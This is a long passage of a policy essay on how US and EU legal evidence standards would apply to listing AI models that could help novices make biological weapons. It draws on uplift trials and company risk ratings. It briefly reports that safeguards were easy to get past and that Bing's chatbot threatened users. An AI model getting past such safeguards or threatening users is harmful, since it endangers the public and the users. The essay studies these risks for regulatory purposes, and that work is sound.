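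The Supreme Court's January 2025 ruling on TikTok also helps the government. The Court upheld a law forcing the app's Chinese owner to sell it or stop operating in the United States, although the government had not shown that China had used the app to spy on Americans. The Court accepted a forecast that Congress had made in legislation, based on reasonable inferences from substantial evidence. A Commerce Secretary acting alone might get less deference.

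Due process is a smaller obstacle than it looks. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court let federal inspectors close a mine without a prior hearing when it put the public in imminent danger, because the owner could get a prompt hearing afterwards. The FRONTIER Act and ARI's blueprint both provide for prompt review, which the June letter did not. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Attorney General would have to sue to collect fines from developers that break the verification rules. That avoids the problem raised by *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), which held that people facing civil penalties for securities fraud have a right to a jury trial.

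Proving the danger itself would be harder. The FRONTIER Act would send every challenge to the federal courts in Washington, where only the Supreme Court can overrule the D.C. Circuit. In the leaded gasoline case, the D.C. Circuit accepted mixed evidence under a statute that used the word "endanger". In the right whale case, it barred worst-case assumptions under one that used "likely". "Foreseeable and material" falls somewhere between the two. If Congress wants the Secretary to resolve doubt in favour of safety, it would be wise to write that into the bill.

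## One AI capability tested against each legal standard

Suppose Congress let a regulator list any AI model that can help novices make biological weapons, and required listed models to pass independent tests and carry strong filters before release. The laws on species and chemicals would treat the same evidence about such a model quite differently. Researchers have studied this danger with people in a laboratory, and the evidence is as mixed as the evidence on lead or GenX.

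### What the trials measured

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone worked alone, without instructions, on standard laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus.

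Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction in success) to 2.62.

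So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36 per cent of the time. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. However, they gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build.

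AI helped much more with work done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

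The gap between the two studies may arise partly because laboratory work depends on manual skill that no chatbot can teach. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and their colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts of the 2025 trial and found that the models had also often given wrong advice, including several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. A new trial could therefore find a larger effect, but nobody appears to have published one.

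Scores on written tests have kept rising, though not evenly. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity group SecureBio, puts OpenAI's newest flagship model at about 61 per cent on a test of practical virology, roughly three percentage points above the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Experts scored 21.6 per cent. The new model did worse than its predecessor on two other biology tests, and SecureBio saw no distinct jump in ability.

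### Expert judgment and company ratings

Experts expected the 2025 trial to show a large effect. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results came out. The median respondent expected 27 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The virologists, who knew the work best, expected 40 per cent, and the forecasters expected 16 per cent.

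The same people estimated the chance that humans would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 per cent, and it fell to 0.2 per cent after they learned the trial's results. The middle half of the original answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range.

OpenAI and Anthropic consider their own models dangerous enough for stronger safeguards. OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models "High" for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon.

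There is little evidence of actual misuse, at least by novices. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five worrying cases of biological research that Anthropic disclosed, but the users were scientists.

### "Likely", and the ban on worst cases

Under the Endangered Species Act's test, the outcome depends on which event has to be likely. If the regulator had to show that a model would probably contribute to a mass killing, it could never list any. Even if the annual chance of a major outbreak from any human cause stayed at 0.3 per cent, the chance over ten years would be only about 3 per cent. A more-likely-than-not test rules out action on any improbable disaster, however severe.

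If the legal standard were instead whether a model is likely to give novices substantial help, the regulator could probably list today's strongest models. It could cite the companies' own judgments, the study of computer-based tasks and the evidence that newer models make fewer mistakes. It would have to address the laboratory trial, which is the best-designed study of the subject, but it could reasonably explain that the trial's models are now more than a year old. A judge who followed the Ninth Circuit's reasoning on bearded seals, which did not require a population count, would not require a second trial. A court could also uphold a refusal to list if the regulator addressed the newer evidence, because nobody has shown in a laboratory that today's strongest models make novices succeed.

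If a court extended the lobster ruling from consultation to listing, it would restrict which figures the regulator could use. The best estimate of the effect for mid-2025 models is 1.4. A regulator that used 2.62 because it was the worst plausible figure would lose in court. So would one that listed every model whose danger it could not rule out, as Anthropic does under its own framework.

Judge Ginsburg also wrote that an adviser should clear an activity unless it can reject the hypothesis of no jeopardy. Taken literally, this would let a regulator assume there was no effect because a trial was too small to detect one. But Ginsburg accepted reasoned predictions, so a regulator could start from 1.4 and explain how much the better advice of 2026 models would raise that figure. Without such an estimate, a court would probably treat the effect as unknown and tell the regulator to disregard it.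 On the present evidence, the listing would probably fail because there is no defensible estimate for current models.

### A small chance of a grave harm

A law that used the words "may endanger" would make the listing much easier to defend. In the leaded gasoline case, Judge Wright let EPA combine inconclusive studies that agreed with one another, and required a lower probability of harm when the harm was graver. When Parry and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a future trial in which AI raised novices' success from 5 to 25 per cent, the median estimate of the annual chance of a major outbreak rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. If each outbreak killed 100,000 people, the increase would mean 400 more expected deaths a year, about twice as many as EPA expected its 1989 asbestos ban to prevent in 13 years.

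This calculation is weakly supported, because the respondents had misjudged the 2025 trial and no trial has found a fivefold effect. But Wright's opinion allows an agency to rely on theoretical projections, and the listing would probably stand because the harm is severe. The dissenters in that case would have asked how much AI adds to what a novice can already find on the internet. Hong and colleagues designed their trial to answer that question, and their main result would have persuaded the dissenters to strike the listing down.

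The US chemicals law would be harder to meet. EPA has to find that a substance poses an unreasonable risk as people actually use it, weighing each study by its quality and relevance. The best-designed study is the 2025 trial and the most relevant scores are from late 2026, but neither measures how many people would try to misuse a model.

The regulator would also have to decide whether to count the filters as reducing risk, much as EPA has to decide whether to count workers' respirators. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards of the time. Companies have since strengthened their filters, but nobody has shown how well the new ones work against a patient novice.

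Some of the evidence is also too sensitive to publish. OpenAI had two experts test whether GPT-6.2 Astra could come up with new biological threats, and they found it weak at this. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's warning that publishing specific findings could be a safety risk. After the quail ruling, a regulator would need a law that allowed it to use secret evidence.

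Judges who review chemical rules also require substantial evidence, and they would probably overturn a finding of unreasonable risk because so little is known about misuse. The regulator could still order companies to produce better evidence, because the chemicals law sets a much lower standard for requiring tests. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, according to a co-author writing for METR (2026). That is several times the price of the quail test but a small sum for a company that trains frontier models.

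### Hazard lists and borrowed findings

The European test for hazardous chemicals would probably allow the listing. A model's capabilities without filters are roughly the closest thing software has to an intrinsic property. ECHA needs evidence of "probable serious effects", and it can then count weaker evidence and gaps in knowledge as reasons for concern.

The titanium dioxide case shows how a developer would challenge a listing. The EU General Court held that a substance that causes tumours only in certain circumstances has no intrinsic property of causing cancer, and the Court of Justice did not decide that point. An AI model cannot make a weapon without a user who has a laboratory, materials and enough skill to follow good advice. If a court regarded those as circumstances outside the model, it would strike down the listing. The regulator would also have to record how it had dealt with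 the 2025 trial, because ECHA lost its case for failing to record its reasoning about dust.

A law like California's, which adopts an outside body's finding, would be the easiest to defend because judges would ask only whether the body had made the finding. The result would depend on which body the legislature chose, and AI has no equivalent of the World Health Organization's cancer agency.

If the law relied on developers' own ratings, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Mythos 5.1 would go on the list at once. The companies would have a strong reason to rate their next models lower. Such ratings can also depend on very few people. MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's separate judgment that Mythos 5.1 could not help with novel weapons, and pointed out that this judgment may rest on fewer than ten experts. An independent panel would have no motive to rate models lower, but it would first have to agree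 on how much help is too much. Turner reports that OpenAI conceded it had no such threshold yet for one simulated laboratory test of GPT-6.2 Astra.

The table applies the six questions to each standard.

| | Species Act: "likely" | Lobster ruling | "May endanger" | Unreasonable risk | EU hazard test | Outside body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What evidence counts? | Existing data, models, expert judgment | The same, but no worst-case figures | Mixed studies and projections | Existing data, plus tests the agency orders | Evidence of intrinsic properties | The body's finding |
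| How probable must the harm be? | More likely than not | More likely than not | Less probable if graver | No fixed figure | "Probable" serious effects | Up to the body |
| How far ahead? | As far as forecasts are reliable | As far as the agency can make reasoned predictions | No fixed limit | No fixed limit | Not an issue | Not an issue |
| Who must prove it? | The agency | The agency | The agency, with wide latitude | The agency | The agency, but gaps add to concern | The body |
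| Do costs count in the finding? | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| How closely do courts check the facts? | Lightly | Lightly, if the agency gives best estimates | Lightly | More strictly | Lightly | Hardly at all |
| Would the listing stand? | Yes, if only the help must be likely | Probably not | Probably | Probably not | Probably | Yes |

### A model, a family or an ability

Nobody appears to have proposed basing a rule for when to regulate AI on the Endangered Species Act. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that the precautionary principle already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. The paper does not set out what a regulator must show before restricting a particular AI model.

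The species law would need changes before it could serve as a template for regulating AI. Listing a species protects it, but listing an AI model would restrict it, so giving the listed thing the benefit of the doubt would favour the developer. A precautionary regulator would have to give the benefit of the doubt to the public.

It is also unclear what the list should contain. The wolverine was the same animal in 2023 as when conservationists first petitioned to list it 29 years earlier. According to METR, companies released four new frontier models during the eight weeks of the 2025 trial. If the regulator listed models by name and took as long as the wildlife agencies do, most listings would cover models that few people still used.

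Even deciding what counts as one model is difficult. SecureBio tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that differed only in their safeguards, and Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also differ only in this way. A regulator might have good evidence that the version without filters is dangerous but no evidence about the version the public uses.

Listing a whole family of models would stop a company from avoiding the listing by renaming its model, much as European governments hope to stop chemical makers from replacing one fluorinated substance with another. But chemists can define a family by molecular structure, whereas Claude and GPT are brands that each cover small, cheap models as well as the strongest ones.

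The regulator could instead list the ability, so that the rule would cover any model that passed an agreed test. This would last longer than a list of model names, but the outcome would depend largely on which test was chosen. A test like Hong and colleagues' would have shown a slight benefit from 2025 models, and a test like Zhang and colleagues' a large one.

Congress could name the ability in a statute and let an agency choose the tests for it, replacing them as newer models make them obsolete. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that legislators often put a general definition in a statute and leave the details to an agency. The statutory definition is harder to challenge in court, and the agency's details are easier to update, though they cannot override the statute.

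The Carnegie Endowment (2025) doubts that agencies can keep such criteria up to date. It proposes regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models, without using the models' characteristics as a trigger. American state laws already do this in part by setting revenue thresholds. Regulating companies avoids having to define a model, but it could miss a small firm that adapts a powerful model whose weights anyone can download. It also gives up the main feature of a listing, an official finding that a particular thing is dangerous.

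### Forecasting ice and forecasting AI

The Arctic listings relied on forecasts with two links, from emissions to ice and from ice to animals. The agencies had physical models for the first link and field research for the second. A forecast about AI and novices would also need two links, from today's AI models to stronger ones and from stronger ones to more success by novices, and the evidence for both is much weaker.

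AI abilities can improve faster than past scores suggest. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test on which people could solve every problem and the leading models scored below 1 per cent. By November the strongest models scored far higher. The March scores did not indicate when that rise would come or how fast it would be.

The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that AI often advances in sudden jumps, and that regulators should therefore give more weight to the worst outcomes when they compare costs and benefits. Under the lobster ruling, a regulator could not give those outcomes extra weight when deciding whether harm is likely, unless the legislature told it to.

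Forecasts about novices erred in the opposite direction. After learning that only 5 per cent of the AI group had finished, Parry and colleagues' respondents predicted that 7 per cent would finish in a 2026 repeat and 11 per cent in a 2030 repeat. Those figures may be too low if bad advice caused as much of the failure as Rodriguez and colleagues suspect. A regulator that relied on them would expect only a modest effect, whereas extrapolating from written tests would lead it to expect a large one.

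In the species cases, an agency may look ahead only as far as it can predict reliably, which for AI might mean months. A regulator could defend the prediction that next year's models will answer virology questions at least as well as this year's, because scores have risen since late 2023. It could not yet predict with any confidence how many novices would succeed in a laboratory, because the only large trial predates the models of 2026. The co-author who wrote for METR proposes running such trials perhaps twice a year, as a check on the quicker tests that companies run on each model. After a few years, regulators could compare a series of forecasts with what happened, as the Fisheries Service did with its sea ice models.

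## What adopting a listing standard would lose and gain

A regulator with only rough forecasts still has to decide how probable a harm must be before restricting an AI model. If a restriction costs C and would prevent a share e of a harm H that has probability p, it prevents p × e × H of damage on average. The restriction is worth imposing when that exceeds C, or when p is greater than C/(eH).

A restriction might cost $10 billion, mostly in services that people go without, and prevent half the losses from a $2 trillion catastrophe. Its expected benefit would exceed its cost if the chance of the catastrophe were above 1 per cent. A regulator that had to show that the catastrophe was more likely than not could not impose the restriction unless the chance exceeded 50 per cent. At 20 per cent, it would have to give up an expected benefit of $200 billion to save $10 billion.

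Suppose instead that the harm is $15 billion. The same restriction would prevent at most $7.5 billion of damage, so its break-even probability would be 133 per cent, and it would lose money even if the harm were certain. A regulator required to ignore cost would still have to impose it once the harm was likely. A law copied from the Endangered Species Act, which requires likely harm and ignores cost, could therefore make regulators act far too late on the catastrophe and needlessly on the smaller harm.

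Judge Wright's sliding scale for leaded gasoline avoids the delay because a lower probability is enough when the harm is graver. Wright never said how much lower. The formula gives the missing constant as C/e, but this depends on cost, which the courts have kept out of endangerment findings.

Estimating p is much harder than doing the division. Parry and colleagues surveyed experts and forecasters, whose estimates of the yearly chance of a major outbreak differed enormously. The formula also assumes that the regulator must choose now, although better evidence may become available. And e can be close to zero if users switch to an unlisted model that is just as dangerous, as chemical makers switched from PFOA to GenX.

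### How long species wait

The Endangered Species Act allows about two years between a petition and a final rule. *Taxa, petitioning agency, and lawsuits affect time spent awaiting listing* (Puckett, Kesler and Greenwald, 2016) found that 1,338 species listed between 1973 and 2014 had waited a median of 12.1 years. *Too few, too late* (Eberhard, Wilcove and Dobson, 2022) grouped species by petition date and found a median wait of 5.9 years for petitions from 1992 to 1999, 9.1 years for 2000 to 2009, and 3.0 years for 2010 to 2020.

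The apparent improvement after 2010 is probably exaggerated, because the study covers only species that the Fish and Wildlife Service had listed, not those still waiting for a decision. In 2010 the Center for Biological Diversity petitioned to list 404 species from the rivers and wetlands of the south-east. *How many species in the United States warrant consideration* (Greenwald, Kemppinen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 159 of them still had no decision fifteen years later. The writers work for the Center, but their count is easy to check.

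Greenwald, Suckling and colleagues (2019), in *Extinction and the U.S. Endangered Species Act*, counted 47 species that died out while the government was considering whether to list them. Half of the plant species listed between 1985 and 1991 had fewer than 120 individuals left when they were listed, and Eberhard and colleagues found no significant change since. They suspect that most of these species had become rare long before anyone petitioned, in which case faster decisions would have helped only some of them.

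The evidence standard seems to explain less of the delay than money and procedure do. Puckett and colleagues found that the government listed more species in years when the listing budget was larger. Funding per listed species has fallen by nearly half since 1985, because the list grew much faster than the budget. The longest waits also came in the decade with the most petitions, although there are too few decades to prove a connection. Twenty or more people review each listing, including many with no specific knowledge of the species and some political appointees. Greenwald and colleagues propose replacing them with two or three qualified reviewers.

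Even a three-year wait for a listing would outlast most frontier AI models. Congress could set a deadline after which a proposed listing takes effect automatically, so opponents would no longer benefit from delay. Companies would then want the regulator to have enough staff to review proposals in time. Until it did, the default would restrict some models that nobody had examined.

### Tellico and the exemption committee

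A Supreme Court case about a dam shows how far a law that ignores cost can go. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned corporation, began building the Tellico Dam in 1967. In 1973 a biologist, David Etnier, discovered a three-inch fish, the snail darter, in the stretch of river that the reservoir would flood. The government listed it as endangered in 1975. When the case came to trial the following year, the dam was about 80 per cent complete. The Authority had spent $78 million and would lose some $53 million if it stopped.

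The trial judge accepted that the dam would probably wipe out the fish but thought it unreasonable to halt a project so near completion. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Act did not allow courts to make that judgment. Congress had meant to stop extinctions "whatever the cost", and it had not changed its mind by continuing to fund the dam.

Congress responded within months by creating the Endangered Species Committee, a group of senior officials that can exempt a project if it has no reasonable alternative and its benefits clearly outweigh those of protecting the species. Journalists call it the God Squad. The committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico in January 1979. Charles Schultze, the president's chief economist, noted that the benefits would not cover even the cost of finishing the dam. Congress then exempted the dam in a spending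 bill, and the reservoir filled that November.

The snail darter survived in other rivers, and the Fish and Wildlife Service took it off the list in 2022. In 2025 Ava Ghezelayagh and colleagues concluded from its anatomy and genes that it was an eastern population of the stargazing darter, not a separate species. The listing had rested on the best science available in 1975. Weighing costs would have stopped the Tellico Dam even if the biology had been wrong.

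The committee granted only two exemptions before 2026, for a dam in Wyoming and some timber sales in Oregon. In January 2025 an executive order required it to meet at least four times a year, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). On 31 March 2026 it exempted all oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Endangered Species Committee* (2026), lifts the duty to consult, the rule against jeopardising a species and the ban on taking listed species for as long as the activity lasts. The safeguards already in the industry's federal programme remain in force.

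The committee granted the exemption without weighing anything, because the Secretary of War, as the administration calls the defence secretary, had found it necessary for national security, and in that case the Act says that the committee "shall grant" one. The committee concluded that the usual application process and standards therefore did not apply. Opponents sued, arguing in a complaint published by Earthjustice that the finding showed no real conflict between drilling and wildlife, only a fear that a future court might halt drilling. In June a federal judge dismissed a separate challenge to the government's 2025 analysis of the drilling because the exemption had made the challenge moot (Farah 2026, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*).

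An exemption committee is a good answer to the $15 billion example. The regulator can honestly call a model dangerous, and the committee can then decide that restricting it costs too much. But this works only if the committee must compare the costs and publish the comparison, as the Tellico committee did. A security clause like the one used for the Gulf would be especially risky in an AI law, because the armed forces buy AI systems and would want exemptions for some of the most capable.

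### Who gains from missing evidence

A law that requires only available evidence does not determine how much evidence will be available. In the goshawk case, the government admitted that it would like to know how many birds there were, but the D.C. Circuit held that the government had no duty to count them. Greenwald and colleagues estimate that nearly 80 per cent of the species that NatureServe, a scientific organisation, classes as imperilled in the United States lack enough information about threats to be considered for listing.

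Nobody planned that ignorance, but with AI, the company that would be restricted also decides which tests to run. If it paid for a trial and found that its model helped novices make weapons, it would have produced the evidence for its own listing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes ordinary legal advice that an engineer's email about a design flaw can later help a company lose a lawsuit. The paper also cites Microsoft, which never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023.

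Leading developers do publish unwelcome results, including tests that led them to add safeguards to their own models. But they have done so voluntarily, at a time when the results could not lead to a legal listing. A listing law would discourage such disclosure unless it also required the tests.

### Getting off the list

The share of species still listed is a poor measure of failure for wildlife, because recovery can take decades. Fortozo reports Doug Burgum's complaint that nearly 97 per cent of the species ever listed are still on the list, which suggests that listings become permanent. Greenwald and colleagues note, however, that listed birds had been protected for an average of 36 years, while their recovery plans expected recovery to take 63. By 2019 the government had removed 39 species because they had recovered. Four others had definitely died out after listing, and another 22 possibly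 had.

The same study estimates that the Act has prevented about 291 extinctions. It assumes that an unprotected listed species would have a 67 per cent chance of dying out within a century, and that each species has been protected for 25 years, the average. Multiplying about 1,740 species by 0.67 and by a quarter gives the total. The 67 per cent figure is the weak point, since it comes from a category of endangered species but is also applied to threatened ones. If the true risk were half as large, the Act would have prevented about 146 extinctions, still several times the number of species lost after listing. The estimate also attributes to the Act whatever other laws and private groups achieved.

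AI models would need a different test for removal from the list. A species can recover, but a model's abilities do not fade, so a regulator that asked whether the model was still dangerous would never remove it. Yet once people can download an equally capable model, restricting the old one prevents almost nothing, so e falls towards zero and the break-even probability rises above 100 per cent. The regulator should therefore have to assess, on a fixed date, what the restriction still prevents.

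### What a list would add

The main gain is that regulators could act before anyone has been hurt. The wildlife agencies listed the polar bear and the bearded seal based on forecasts while both animals were numerous, and the courts agreed that the agencies did not have to wait for a decline. Most liability law, by contrast, requires an injury first.

A listing also leaves a public record. Critics of the polar bear listing could use the published file to find and challenge weaknesses in its population models. The Commerce Department's letter about Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave its critics no comparable record to examine. An AI regulator could not publish everything, because some test results would help people build weapons, but it could publish its reasoning and say what it had withheld.

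Petitions would let people outside the government start the process. Most recent additions to the species list began that way, according to Eberhard and colleagues. Of the 404 species in the 2010 petition, 374 passed the first screening, and the Service turned down only ten for insufficient or contrary information. The petition also prompted surveys of little-studied animals, and the Center withdrew 139 species after researchers found more populations, revised the classification or judged the threat smaller than it had seemed. No one outside government appears to have a comparable right to demand a decision about an AI model, although the EU's scientific panel can send the Commission an alert.

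Petitions have drawbacks. The Service received the most petitions in the decade when species waited longest to be listed, and AI companies would have an obvious motive to petition against their competitors. A screening test would stop the weakest petitions, and the regulator could require petitioners to disclose who paid for them.

Judges would then check whether the regulator had explained its decision. The wolverine and walrus cases show that judges can catch a decision that contradicts the agency's own evidence. Judges are much less useful when time matters, as the wolverine waited more than seven years for protection after its supporters won in court.

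### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

How much evidence AI regulation should need has been in dispute since Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Newsom said California's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new rules until people understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

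Researchers have made more careful versions of the case. Rishi Bommasani and 16 others argued in 2024 that a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further and argued that estimating the probability of a disaster from artificial general intelligence is meaningless because there is no past data to calibrate the estimate.

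If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, there is no usable probability p to put into the break-even formula. A "more likely than not" rule would have the same problem, and a government that leaves a dangerous technology alone is also acting on a probability. Their better point is that the costs of a restriction are fairly certain, while people can use a speculative estimate to justify almost any policy.

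Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is skewed because companies disclose selectively, researchers study what is easy to measure, and an unprecedented disaster leaves no evidence in advance. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. They add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades calling for more research to postpone regulation, and that five of the 2024 article's 17 writers had business ties it did not disclose. These are good reasons to scrutinize a demand for more evidence, but they do not show that the demand is wrong. Some early alarms, such as the one over Duluth's drinking water, were false.

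Their most useful argument distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it, for instance by making them register a model or report accidents. Casper and colleagues concede that limited scientific evidence can justify delaying a substantive rule. But for a process rule, they think it is a reason to adopt the rule sooner, because the rule will produce the missing evidence, and they call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible".

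The two camps are closer than their quarrel suggests. After the veto, Newsom commissioned a study from three research leaders, and Bommasani was one of its two lead writers. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that evidence includes comparisons with past cases, modelling, simulations and deliberate attempts to make a system fail, as well as harm that has already happened. They write that people can predict a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without watching one explode. They recommend public reporting, outside evaluation and accident reporting, largely to generate evidence, and they still want policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk.

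The courts that upheld the Arctic listings took much the same view of what counts as evidence. However, the nuclear comparison overstates how well AI hazards can be predicted. Physicists had a tested theory of chain reactions, but no theory of that quality predicts how many novices a chatbot will enable to make weapons. Bommasani and colleagues also endorse no particular law and leave open how much evidence is enough, which depends on how much the rule would cost and how bad the harm would be.

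### Repairing the standard

The simplest way to fix a law that relies on available evidence is to make developers produce evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would help, including registration, independent risk assessments, monitoring after release, protection for whistleblowers and a power for courts to compare one developer's safety records with another's. Several already exist in California or the EU. A duty to report is weak if the company chooses the tests, so the regulator should specify a core set and decide who runs them. It could also treat a missing result as a failed test. The lobster ruling stops an agency from presuming on its own authority that missing data would have been unfavourable, so Congress would have to write that presumption into the law. Congress could limit it to evidence that the developer was able to produce.

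Temporary listing would let a regulator act on weak evidence without committing to a permanent listing. In a 1989 case about an emergency listing of the desert tortoise, the D.C. Circuit said that an agency must rely even on inconclusive data, and that such data had to suffice "at that stage".

The $2 trillion example shows the potential value of a temporary listing. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the model would cause the catastrophe, and that the danger and the cost of the restriction are spread evenly over ten years. A ten-year restriction gains $10 billion on average. If a test could show within a year whether the model was dangerous, waiting for the result and restricting the model only if it was dangerous would gain about $17.8 billion, because the regulator would usually avoid the cost of a restriction. Also restricting the model during the year of testing would raise the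 gain to about $18.8 billion.

No test of dangerous biological help is yet that decisive, and a less reliable test would reduce both of the larger figures. Expiry dates also create an incentive to delay. Emergency protection for a species can lapse before the agency has finished its work, and an AI company could use up a similar time limit by handing over its results late. The time limit should start when the regulator receives the results.

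Graded consequences address the break-even problem more directly. A regulator that can only do nothing or halt a model needs a great deal of evidence to act, but one with less costly options can act sooner. The figures below are invented. Each probability is the point at which it becomes worth moving from the option in the row above to the next, given the extra cost and the extra harm prevented.

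| Duty | Total cost | Share of harm prevented | Chance needed if the harm is $2 trillion | Chance needed if the harm is $15 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test and report | $0.1 billion | 5 per cent | 0.1 per cent | 13 per cent |
| Add filters and tighter security | $2 billion | 25 per cent | 0.5 per cent | 63 per cent |
| Halt the release | $10 billion | 50 per cent | 1.6 per cent | Never worthwhile |

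Halting the release is now justified only if the chance of catastrophe is at least 1.6 per cent, up from 1 per cent when a halt was the only option, because filters already prevent half as much harm as a halt would for a fifth of the cost. For the $15 billion harm, testing is worth requiring at fairly modest odds, but a halt never is. If the odds of that harm are below 13 per cent, the paperwork would cost more than the expected harm it prevents, unless the information is valuable for other reasons.

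The Endangered Species Act has two grades, endangered and threatened, and a government can remove the protections attached to the lower one without changing the list. The Fish and Wildlife Service largely did so in July 2026 by ending automatic protection for newly listed threatened species. A coalition of environmental groups has sued over the repeal, according to *Greens sue to overturn repeal of ESA blanket rule* (Fortozo, 2026). An AI law could avoid the same weakness by setting minimum duties for each grade in the statute and letting the regulator add duties but not remove those minimums.
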